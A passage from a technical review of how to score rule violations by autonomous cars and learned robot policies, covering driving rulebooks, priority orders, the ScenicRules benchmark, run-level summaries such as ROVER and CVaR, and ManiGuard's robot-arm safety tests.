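The published versions differ. The 2022 paper simulated 1,000 futures over 1.5 seconds, while Lin, Xing and colleagues later simulated 1,500 over 1.56 seconds and added inputs such as the distance to the stop line. Their version also narrows the sideways range from 5 m to 1.5 m when the car's speed drops below 4 m/s, so a car that slows from 4.1 to 3.9 m/s may get a noticeably different score even though its situation has hardly changed.

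Some of this dependence is useful. A loaded lorry needs more room to stop than a small car, so the same gap should get a worse score for the lorry. The horizon and the range of motions are harder to justify from the physics. The method draws end states evenly from the range, so P is a share of possible manoeuvres, not the probability of what a driver will do. Lin and colleagues note that evaluators can use a different distribution if they know how the vehicle tends to behave.

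For a learned controller, an engineer could find this out by running the policy from each state. If the policy never brakes in time, the simulated futures would reflect that. But two policies in the same situation would get different scores, because the score would measure the policy's behavior as well as the situation.

A car that is still driving needs this kind of prediction because it has to act before a violation becomes serious. When an engineer grades a finished trace, the recording already shows what happened next. Halder and colleagues use this kind of information in a measure that combines the size of a breach with how long it lasts. It can distinguish a car that leaves its lane and returns from one that goes just as far over the line and stays there. The engineer has to choose how to weight duration against distance, but doesn't have to simulate random futures. The measure cannot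 detect a narrow escape, in which a car had almost no way to avoid a crash but the other driver happened to brake.

Simpler formulas can also capture some of the dynamics. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) converts margins into times, for example by dividing distances by a ship's maximum speed. This puts different predicates on a common scale, but a distance divided by the maximum speed does not depend on whether the ship is approaching or moving away. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) measures lane intrusions by the time left until a sideways collision, which depends on the direction of motion. Its 25 rules also show why evaluators need to publish their definitions. Some rules refer to the path a human expert drove in the recording, and the rules on turn signals and lane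 choice are placeholders that no car can violate.

Gressenbuch and Althoff trained networks to predict violations up to four seconds ahead. The networks did better on average with the handmade margins as inputs than with the vehicles' states alone. They predicted speeding well over the whole period, but could not predict unnecessary braking more than about two seconds ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses the robustness of traffic rules as a reward to train a critic, a network that estimates future reward. A motion planner uses the critic's output directly as its cost function. The critic learns from the consequences of the planner's own choices, so it does not need a separate set of random motions. But it would also learn any flaw in the robustness score, such as a near-zero penalty for running a stop sign.

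## Driving rulebooks: ranking violations of many rules and checking the ranking against people

In Austin, a scooter rider fell out of the bike lane into the path of a driverless Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane, missed the rider and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. If engineers score each rule separately, they learn that the car avoided a collision and left its lane, but not whether that was the right choice. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a specification must also state which rules matter more.

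Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a format for specifying how self-driving cars should behave, which they developed while building such cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, and each rule has its own violation score. The score is zero if the car keeps the rule and grows with the severity of the breach. Rules can come from traffic law, ethics or local custom. No situation counts as impossible in this format, because the car should choose the least bad trajectory even if every available one is bad.

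### How priorities rank two trajectories

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If the rules form a single list, this is the strict priority order that Halder and colleagues use for motion planning, in which a lower rule counts only when the trajectories tie on every higher rule. The comparison never adds scores of rules at different levels, so those scores don't need a common unit.

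A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can choose among four trajectories around an obstacle. The most important rule is not to get blocked, and the least important is to keep the path short. Keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in the lane rank between these two, and neither has priority over the other.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Path length |
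|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | shortest |
| b | no | yes | no | second shortest |
| c | no | no | yes | second longest |
| d | no | no | yes | longest |

All the other trajectories rank above a, and c ranks above d because it is shorter. But b has no rank relative to c or d, since it breaks the clearance rule and they break the lane rule. The order becomes b, c, d, a if an engineer puts lane keeping above clearance, and c, d, b, a with the opposite priority. Censi and colleagues consider the incomplete ranking useful, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to developers. But it also means that someone grading a learned controller cannot rank some pairs of runs.

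*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) closes such gaps by requiring that, for any two rules, either one outranks the other or both have equal priority. If the most important rules that two trajectories break have equal priority, the trajectory with the lower maximum violation score on rules of that priority is better. In one of the paper's examples, lane keeping and the speed limit have equal priority, so a trajectory whose highest violation score on these two rules is 0.1 ranks above one whose highest is 0.4. Comparing scores across rules brings back the problem of units, because someone has to decide how many centimetres outside the lane are as bad as one kilometre per hour over the limit.

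### Scores for a single rule

Engineers write rulebooks expecting that the car will sometimes have to break a rule, so the score has to remain useful after a breach. If compliance with a 45 km/h speed limit is scored only as 0 or 1, a car that has exceeded the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. These two measures can rank the same breaches differently. Ten seconds at 50 km/h is worse than two seconds at 80 km/h by time alone, but milder by the product, which is 50 for the first and 70 for the second.

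For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues recommend measuring the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then lowers the score even when the car can no longer avoid the collision. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, hitting someone at 40 km/h scores about four times as high as hitting them at 20 km/h. Chang and colleagues use a similar score, which adds the energy the car loses to the energy the pedestrian or cyclist gains.

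For the rule that a car must stay on the drivable area, Chang and colleagues start with how much of the car's footprint is outside that area. This measure stops growing once the whole car is outside, however far it continues, so they add the square of the distance between the car and the drivable area. The table applies this score to a hypothetical car with a footprint of 9 m².

| Position of the car | Area outside | Area plus squared distance |
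|---|---|---|
| Half outside | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Just fully outside | 9 | 9 |
| 1 m beyond the edge | 9 | 10 |
| 10 m beyond the edge | 9 | 109 |

The distance is zero while any part of the car is still inside, so the second term does not affect small breaches. The run's score is the highest value reached at any moment.

### Maximum or sum

A car usually passes several road users in one run and is near each for several moments. Xiao and colleagues therefore define three scores for each rule. The instantaneous score measures the breach at one moment with respect to one road user. Combining these scores over time gives the instance score for that road user, and combining the instance scores gives the total. Engineers can combine scores by taking the maximum, adding them up or using a formula between the two.

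In the invented example below, two cars must keep at least 1 m away from pedestrians. Each car passes five people, and the instance score is the largest shortfall in distance.

| Run | Shortfalls (m) | Maximum | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too close to everyone | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Very close to one person | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

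The second run is worse by the maximum, and the first is worse by the sum. A compromise is to square the shortfalls before adding them, so that it takes thirteen breaches of 20 cm to outweigh one of 70 cm. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026), which presents a learned driving planner, uses a smooth version of these squares for its rule costs.

A sum over time steps also doubles when the same drive is recorded at twice the rate, unless the engineer multiplies each term by the length of the step. Because the sum grows with the length of the drive and the number of people the car meets, it is best for comparing runs through the same scene.

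### ScenicRules and its error value

ScenicRules is a benchmark that combines 19 formal driving rules with simulated traffic scenes. The 19 rules can be ordered by priority in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang and colleagues sort them into groups and rank the groups. The baseline order starts with safety-critical rules such as avoiding collisions, then rules about road structure such as staying on the correct side. Safety-enhancing rules such as clearance come next, then predictability to other drivers and precautionary measures. Progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can change the order, for example by putting progress above the road rules for an ambulance on duty.

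The benchmark gives each run an error value, which is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In the paper's example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a run that breaks the collision rule (8) and the rule on clearance to the right (1) has an error value of 9. Breaking a rule always adds more to the error value than breaking all the lower-priority rules combined, because the weights of those m rules add up to at most 2ᵐ − 1.

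The error value depends on which rules the car broke, not on how badly it broke them. In this example, a bump at walking pace and a fatal crash both add 8, and the scores for collision energy and distance from the road have no effect.

This loss of detail is the price of a single number. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, note that no single real number can express strict priority over two scores that vary continuously. Suppose a function f did so, with higher values for worse runs. The argument then has three steps:

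1. For each score a on the top rule, f(a, 0) would have to be lower than f(a, 1), so each a has its own interval between these two values.
2. The intervals cannot overlap, because every run with a higher score on the top rule must have a higher value of f.
3. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be as many fractions as real numbers, and there are not.

The error value avoids the problem because n rules that are either kept or broken have only 2ⁿ combinations. Penlington and colleagues keep the continuous scores and add them with weights, shrinking the lower-priority weights towards zero as an optimiser improves the trajectory. The weighted sum eventually ranks any two given trajectories correctly, but in general no fixed set of weights does so for all pairs.

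*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches. Its reward depends first on which rules a trajectory satisfies, with weights that grow exponentially with priority. Among trajectories that satisfy the same rules, the one with the highest average robustness ranks first, regardless of the rules' priority. Suppose two trajectories both collide but satisfy two lesser rules, with robustness values of −0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 for the first and −0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 for the second. The first has the worse collision but ranks higher because its average is higher. An engineer who wants both strict priority and the size of each breach should therefore report the whole list of robustness values.

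### Checking the ranking against people

Any priority order reflects someone's judgement, and other people may disagree with it. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collected data that can be used to test for agreement. The data cover 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible car trajectories, and annotators chose the better of two trajectories at a time. For one pair, eight people preferred the first and two the second. Chang and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the votes on each pair into one aggregate preference, then checked how often their rulebook chose the same trajectory.

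| Method | Agreement with the aggregate preference |
|---|---|
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| ScenicRules rulebook | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| ScenicRules rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% ± 2.0 |
| Random forest | 82.3% ± 2.4 |
| ScenicRules rulebook with priorities fitted to each scenario | 85.1–86.0% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, did slightly better than the basic rulebook, but the difference is small compared with the variation between test runs. The rulebook performed almost as well without being trained on the preferences, which is good evidence that its rules and priorities are sensible.

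People also disagree with one another. The median annotator agreed with the aggregate preference about 84% of the time, and Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's 20% disagreement to such variation. But a rulebook with a faulty rule may contradict a nearly unanimous majority, even if its disagreement rate is similar to that of an annotator who differs from the majority mostly on close cases.

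The result for fitted priorities is weaker evidence. The researchers kept the safety-critical group at the top and reordered the other four groups, which allows 24 orders per scenario. They chose the order that best matched the preferences and reported its agreement with those same preferences. The default order was one of the options, so agreement could not fall. Some of the gain probably does reflect real differences between situations, as Chang and colleagues conclude, but showing how much would require a test on new preferences.

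They also changed the definitions of individual rules while keeping the priorities fixed.

| Change to a definition | Agreement | Preferences that changed | Cases where a different rule decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: sum of breaches instead of the maximum | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: "front", "left" and "right" depend on the car's heading, not its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
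| Correct side of the road: only the car's centre has to be on it | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The choice between maximum and sum hardly mattered in these scenarios, although it could matter more on a long drive past many people. Judging the side of the road by the car's centre made the rulebook agree with people less often. By this measure, a car with a third of its width in the oncoming lane commits no violation. The change to "front", "left" and "right" altered few preferences but changed the deciding rule 251 times. An engineer using the rulebook to explain why one run is worse than another would therefore often give a different reason, even when the ranking stayed the same.

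These tests compared violation scores rule by rule, so they support the ranking but not the error value, which leaves out the size of each breach. They also checked only the order of two trajectories, so a rulebook could agree with people on every pair while its scores greatly overstate or understate how much worse one trajectory is.

A small survey suggests that a larger penalty for the worse trajectory may not make the choice clearer to people. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compared a safety-first ranking with people's choices in seven scenarios. Everyone agreed with the ranking in two scenarios where the worse trajectory had penalties of 160 and 71, but agreement was among the weakest in another where the penalty was 120. The paper attributes weak agreement to choices that depended on progress, how simple the manoeuvre was, or less noticeable safety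 cues.

### Violations the car did not cause

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook ranks a lane change highest, because it gives the pedestrians more room and clearance has priority over predictability. Most annotators preferred the car to stay on course. Chang and colleagues explain that the pedestrians had caused the clearance violation, so people did not think it justified an abrupt manoeuvre.

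Fitting the priorities to this scenario puts predictability above clearance, which gives the right answer here but for the wrong reason. The same order would also rank a car that steers towards a group of pedestrians above one that makes an abrupt manoeuvre to give them room. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car starts from those that others start.

Censi and colleagues had already made this distinction for collisions. In their example, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. The rulebook has one rule against collisions that are the car's fault and a lower-priority rule against collisions that others cause. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, since it would be at fault for a crash in the oncoming lane. But strict priority makes even the lightest collision that is the car's fault worse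 than the most violent one that someone else causes. That may suit a company worried about liability, but a person in the other vehicle would probably care more about how violent the crash is.

Splitting a rule by fault is similar to the use of assumptions in controller synthesis. The clearance rule rests on the assumption that pedestrians don't walk up to moving cars, but these pedestrians did. A specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee" would then exempt the car from the rule entirely. A rulebook with separate rules still counts the breach, at a lower priority, so the car should still keep its distance when nothing more important prevents it.

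Another approach, from Xiao and colleagues, is to search for a trajectory that the same vehicle could have driven with less violation, and to fail the original only if the search finds one. A car that breaks a minor rule because every alternative was worse can therefore pass. This would also work for a learned policy, since the search needs only the recorded trajectory and a model of the vehicle. However, it uses the complete motion of all other road users, so a policy can fail for not foreseeing what a pedestrian would do. A trajectory also fails if the alternative is only slightly better. Xiao and colleagues suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

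### A rule-based planner and a trained policy

Chang and colleagues used the benchmark in the driving simulator MetaDrive to compare a rule-based planner that follows a given path with a policy trained with PPO. They tested both controllers in 200 common traffic scenes and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports, with 30 variations of each scene. The error values in the table range from 0, if the car keeps every rule, to 1, if it breaks them all.

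| Scenes | Some rule broken, rule-based | Some rule broken, trained | Average error value, rule-based | Average error value, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no pedestrians or cyclists | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, no pedestrians or cyclists | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

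A pass-or-fail test would be misleading for these controllers. In common scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, the trained policy broke some rule much more often than the planner, but their average error values were almost the same. Many of the policy's additional failures must therefore have involved only low-priority rules. In near-accidents, both controllers broke a rule in nearly every sample, but the policy's average error value was about half the planner's in scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, and less than half in scenes with them. The planner may have done worse because it follows a fixed path, while the policy can swerve.

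The average error value does not show how often the most serious rules were broken. Suppose there are ten rules in strict order, and the top one forbids collisions. Breaking only the top rule gives an error value of about 0.5, and breaking only the third gives about 0.125. A policy that collides in a quarter of its runs and breaks no other rule then has about the same average as one that breaks only the third rule in every run. Even the trained policy's lower averages in near-accidents do not prove that it crashed less often or less violently.

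A search algorithm also chose the samples to provoke failures, using the result of each run to select the next variation, including details such as the speed of the other cars. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often either controller would break a rule in ordinary traffic. Because the search responded to each controller's results, the two may have faced different variations of the same scene. A fairer comparison would run both on one fixed set of samples. The test also covers only one trained policy, which came with the simulator, so it does not show how trained policies compare with rule-based planners in general.

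### When a trivial breach outranks a grave one

The baseline order of ScenicRules can produce a ranking that few drivers would accept, because strict priority allows no trade-offs between levels. Suppose one car crosses the centre line by 10 cm to give a cyclist plenty of room, and another stays on its side and passes within 10 cm of the cyclist. If neither breaks a safety-critical rule, the second car ranks higher, because keeping to the correct side of the road has priority over clearance.

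There are also good reasons for strict priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends it with the example of a robot told to take the car and fetch a coffee. If the trip would kill someone, no amount of coffee should make up for the death. The paper acknowledges that strict priority is much harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put any reduction in this risk above everything else would never drive.

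*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the range of possible violation scores into one number, such as their average or their worst case. The rule's new score is the amount by which this number exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. Trajectories at or below the threshold tie on that rule, and less important rules decide between them.

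In the paper's example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Someone might trip into the road whatever the car does. Others might cross if the car slows down, thinking it is letting them pass. The violation score for a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact, in m/s.

| Response of the car | Chance of a collision | Score if someone enters the road | Average score | Worst case |
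|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slows down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves 1 m sideways | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed does, but the collision would be less violent. Slowing down therefore scores worse on average but better in the worst case.

If the engineer sets a threshold of zero on the average or the worst case and allows no departure from the lane, the car would have to brake to a stop beside every such group. If the engineer accepts a collision probability of 0.1%, keeping speed is best, since it breaks no other rule. If the engineer accepts only a lower probability, the car has to brake hard or move sideways, depending on whether the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 m. Slowing down gently is best if the engineer uses the worst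 case with a threshold between 175 and 225 and does not allow the deviation. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for every choice of risk measure and threshold.

A threshold prevents the car from pursuing ever smaller improvements on the top rule, but only when the violation of that rule is below the threshold. A trajectory that slightly exceeds the threshold still ranks below one that stays within it but badly violates every lower-ranked rule.

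Treating two scores as tied whenever they are close can make the ranking circular. This can happen, for example, if clearance has priority over comfort and differences in clearance of up to 10 cm count as ties.

| Trajectory | Clearance breach | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 3 |
| B | 8 cm | 2 |
| C | 16 cm | 1 |

Comparisons between three trajectories can form a cycle in which B beats A on comfort, C beats B on comfort, and A beats C on clearance. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds cannot cause such cycles, because each trajectory's score on a rule does not depend on the trajectory it is compared with.

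Another option is to give up strict priority. The planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency) with weights that differ by orders of magnitude. It squares each breach, so very small breaches add almost no penalty even in the top tier, and a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a breach in a higher one. This can resolve the case of the cyclist sensibly, but the designer again has to decide how heavily to weigh each rule against the others, as with preset penalties in reinforcement learning.

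An engineer can also keep strict priority and split rules by severity. In the cyclist example, a rule against passing closer than half a metre could rank above the centre-line rule, while a rule requiring a more comfortable distance ranks below it. The car that crosses the line by 10 cm would then rank higher, as most drivers would expect. But a car that passes at 49 cm would rank below one that passes at 51 cm and drives entirely on the wrong side of the road, so the engineer would probably have to split the centre-line rule as well.

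## Black-box robot policies: combining scores across many runs

A violation score describes one run of a policy, and the next run may go very differently. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two learned policies that fold a T-shirt with a pair of robot arms. They ran each policy five times from each of five starting positions of the shirt. Policy A succeeded in 72% of runs and policy B in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so an unlucky choice of positions could have made either policy look far better than the other. After someone reorganised the lab, policy A failed all eight new runs from four of the positions, where it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20.

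Regulators often have only such runs to go on. They can watch a robot but can't inspect the network that controls it, which makes the policy a black box. For each rule, they get one score per run and have to decide how to summarise the scores.

### Three summaries of one list

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for this situation. A regulator writes the safety rules in STL, records a set of runs, and computes each run's robustness value for each rule. As before, a negative value means a violation. The regulator then calculates three summaries for each rule.

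| Summary | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total robustness value (TRV) | The sum of the values over all runs |
| Largest robustness value (LRV) | The lowest value in any run, which is the worst violation |
| Average violation robustness value (AVRV) | The average over only the runs that broke the rule |

The published results give TRV as an average over runs, not a sum, which allows comparisons between tests with different numbers of runs.

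These summaries can rank the same policies in different orders. In the invented example below, three policies each make ten runs under the rule that a robot must stay at least 2 m from people.

| Policy | Robustness values (m) | Runs passed | Average | Worst | Average among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five of +0.5, five of −0.1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| B | nine of +0.5, one of −1.5 | 90% | 0.30 | −1.5 | −1.50 |
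| C | five of +0.5, four of −0.1, one of −1.5 | 50% | 0.06 | −1.5 | −0.38 |

B passes a larger share of runs and has a better average score, while A has a better worst run and a better average among failures. An engineer could reasonably prefer either, depending on how much worse it is to come within half a metre of someone once than to come 10 cm too close five times.

Preferring C to B has no such justification, because C behaves like B except that four of B's safe runs have become slight violations. Yet C's average failure is about a quarter as severe as B's, because the slight failures dilute the severe one. One remedy is to average over all runs, counting each safe run as zero. This gives −0.05 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.19 for C, and a policy cannot improve this score by failing more often.

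### A racing game and a wheeled robot

Sakano and colleagues tried the procedure on two policies trained with PPO. One drives a kart in the Super Nintendo game *Mario Kart*, and the other steers a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to random targets among obstacles. They scored each policy, changed its reward in response, trained it further and scored it again. Each cell below gives the result before and after retraining.

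| Rule | Runs passed | Average | Worst | Average among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 | −11.45 → −5.25 |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: after starting a sharp turn, do not accelerate until it levels out | 87% → 95% | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 | −1.56 → −2.13 |
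| TurtleBot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| TurtleBot: reach the target within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 | −0.48 → −0.31 |
| TurtleBot: move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 | −0.14 → −0.13 |

The share of runs that passed rose for every rule, by an average of 39.5 percentage points. The paper reports an average of 43.8, apparently because it uses a gain of 53 points for the TurtleBot's sharp turns instead of 27 (from 9% to 36%).

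The first policy broke the speed limit in 70% of its runs, by more than 11 km/h on average. Yet its average score for the speed limit was −0.13, which suggests that it almost complied. The remaining runs must have stayed about 26 km/h below the limit to bring the average so close to zero.

The acceleration rule shows the dilution effect in real data. Retraining reduced failures from 13 to 5 in 100 runs and roughly halved the total violation. The average violation per failure still got worse, probably because retraining eliminated the milder failures.

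The robustness value does not grade violations of the track rule. Every failing run scored −19, and the published averages are consistent with a score of +1 for every run that passed. The game records the surface under the kart as a category, not a distance, so there is no margin to measure. A kart that leaves the track for slightly too long gets the same score as one that never returns.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's feedback. The first TurtleBot policy was undertrained, and the second had both a new reward and a few hundred more training episodes. Sakano and colleagues did not train a policy with the old reward for as long as the second one. Their abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving on the real robot, but that figure matches the simulated pass rates. The evidence from the real robot is a comparison of paths, in which both policies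 reached the target and the retrained one drove more smoothly.

### From scores to recommendations

To compare whole policies, the regulator gives each rule a weight, multiplies the rule's three summaries by it, and adds up the results. The sum combines kilometres per hour with turning rates, which brings back the units problem. The paper's severity bands have the same problem. In the racing game, a violation below −10 counts as severe and one above −5 as mild under every rule, so all the acceleration failures count as mild.

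The regulator also gives the designer a recommendation for each rule:

- If all three summaries are close to zero, no change is necessary.
- If all three are strongly negative, the designer should improve the policy.
- If the worst violation is far below the average among failures, the designer should investigate rare, severe cases.

In response to this feedback, the designers increased the kart's penalties for speeding and leaving the track. They also penalised the TurtleBot for abrupt changes in turning and increased its penalty for being close to obstacles.

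The test for rare, severe cases compares the worst violation with the average among failing runs. If only one run fails, the two values are equal and the test misses it. The retrained kart, for example, followed the track rule in 99 runs and scored −19 in the other. None of the three recommendations fits this result. Comparing the worst run with the average over all runs (−19 against 0.8) would have flagged it.

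### Averaging over the worst runs

Tail-risk measures summarise only the bad end of the list. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) applied them to robustness values, and Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the method. They define the cost Z of a run as its robustness value with the sign changed, so a higher Z is worse. For a level β between 0 and 1, there are two common measures:

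- The value-at-risk, VaR, is the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least β.
- The conditional value-at-risk, CVaR, is the average of Z over the worst 1 − β of runs. (This description is exact when Z varies continuously.)

Tetteh and Fleming's average over the worst tenth of runs is a CVaR of training costs. The measures for the three invented policies with β = 0.8 are as follows.

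| Policy | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 |

B has the best VaR and appears to keep a comfortable margin, but only because its one bad run lies beyond the 80% level. CVaR includes that run and also ranks C below B, as it should. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) recommends CVaR based on a similar comparison, in which two systems look safe by VaR but one has negative average robustness over the worst cases.

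Lindemann and colleagues tested four neural networks that steer a simulated car through two left turns in CARLA. Each network was run 1,000 times with random starting positions and steering noise, and had to stay within 2.25 m of the planned path. Which of the two best controllers ranked first depended on how the scores were summarized. The margins below are the sample averages implied by the published bounds.

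| Controller | Runs passed | Average margin | Average margin in the worst 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates an expert driving program | 97.5% | 0.43 m | 0.09 m |
| Uses a safety function learned from the expert | 86.3% | 0.56 m | −0.29 m |

The controller with the safety function stayed closer to the path on average, but its bad runs were worse, so Lindemann and colleagues preferred the imitator for this rule. Those bad runs went wrong early. When the rule applied only after the first ten seconds, the controller with the safety function passed all 1,000 runs, while the imitator still passed 97.5%. The choice of controller therefore depends on the rule as well as on how the scores are combined.

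These measures need only recorded runs, so they suit black-box policies. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) applies the same kind of estimate to neural controllers.

### What a sample cannot show

A tail average depends on few runs, so it is hard to estimate. Lindemann and colleagues calculated bounds that contain the true CVaR with a probability of at least 99%. For the imitator, the bounds on the average cost in the worst 15% of runs were −2.35 and 1.44. But they had cut off the robustness values at −1.25 and 2.25, so the cost could only lie between −2.25 and 1.25. Even after 1,000 runs, the bounds did not exclude any possible value. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are very conservative, and drop CVaR from their later comparisons. The cut-off also means that a car 10 m beyond the limit counts the same as one 1.25 m beyond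 it.

Their bound on VaR is tighter, but it is finite only with enough runs. For N runs and an error probability of δ, the bound must cover a fraction β + √(ln(2/δ)/2N) of the sampled runs. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.136. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so there is no finite bound for any β above about 0.86. Bounding the worst 1% of cases (β = 0.99) at the same confidence would take more than 18,000 runs.

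Other methods need fewer runs, but they can still miss rare violations. If a policy breaks a rule with probability p, then N independent runs contain no violation with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 3% and N = 100, this is about 5%, so 100 clean runs are fairly strong evidence that the violation rate is below 3%. But a policy that causes a serious crash once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing the same test. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and even that would put no limit on how severe the violations are.

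The calculation also assumes that the robot will operate under the same conditions as in the test. In the reorganised lab, the shirt-folding policy's earlier successes did not predict its performance. Sakano and colleagues say that their procedure does not address rare events or how well the test runs cover the possible situations.

### Robot arms in household tasks

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The 200 simulated tasks fall into six families, and each has safety rules separate from its goal.

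| Family | Task | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Take an object from among tableware | Knock over, drop or spill nothing |
| Cabinet | Put an object in a drawer | Knock over or drop nothing |
| Stack | Take an object from a stack | Knock over or drop nothing |
| Lid | Cover a container and move it | Keep it on the table until the lid is on, and never drop it |
| Jar | Close a jar and move it | Keep it on the table until it is closed, and never tip or drop it |
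| Dusty | Clean a container, then pour food into it | Never touch or drop the food |

The rules are temporal-logic formulas, and a monitor checks them at every step. Peng and colleagues tested Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 and Hugging Face's SmolVLA as released. They also fine-tuned these three models and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on 40 safe demonstrations per task. The table covers 600 runs per policy in the standard scenes. The column without Clutter comes from the published counts.

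| Policy | Touched a task object | Broke a rule | Broke a rule, runs with contact | The same, without Clutter | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, released | 41% | 22.3% | 54.0% | 61% | 0.3% |
| π0, released | 56% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 51% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLA, released | 33% | 16.8% | 51.2% | 61% | 0% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 17.5% | 20.9% | 29% | 29.8% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 96% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 35% | 27.0% |
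| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 87% | 28.0% | 32.2% | 46% | 15.5% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 89% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 58% | 7.5% |

The released SmolVLA has a lower overall violation rate than every fine-tuned policy, but it touched a task object in only a third of its runs and broke a rule in half of those. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring violations among runs with contact. They also show that success is a poor substitute for safety, since each fine-tuned policy broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs.

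The violation rate among runs with contact still depends on which tasks a policy makes contact in. No policy broke a rule in the Clutter tasks, which supplied 42% of the released π0's runs with contact. Excluding them raises that policy's rate from 30% to 51%. Outside Clutter, fine-tuning made little difference to how safely SmolVLA handled objects.

The perfect record in Clutter is doubtful. It covers 5,775 simulated runs by seven policies, some of which could hardly do the task. When Peng and colleagues ran three fine-tuned policies on a real arm in a matching Clutter scene, a human operator recorded violations in 57 of 180 runs. Across twelve matched settings, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The weak correlation in violation rates may be partly because an operator scored the real runs and the monitor scored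 the simulated ones.

### Starting the clock at first contact

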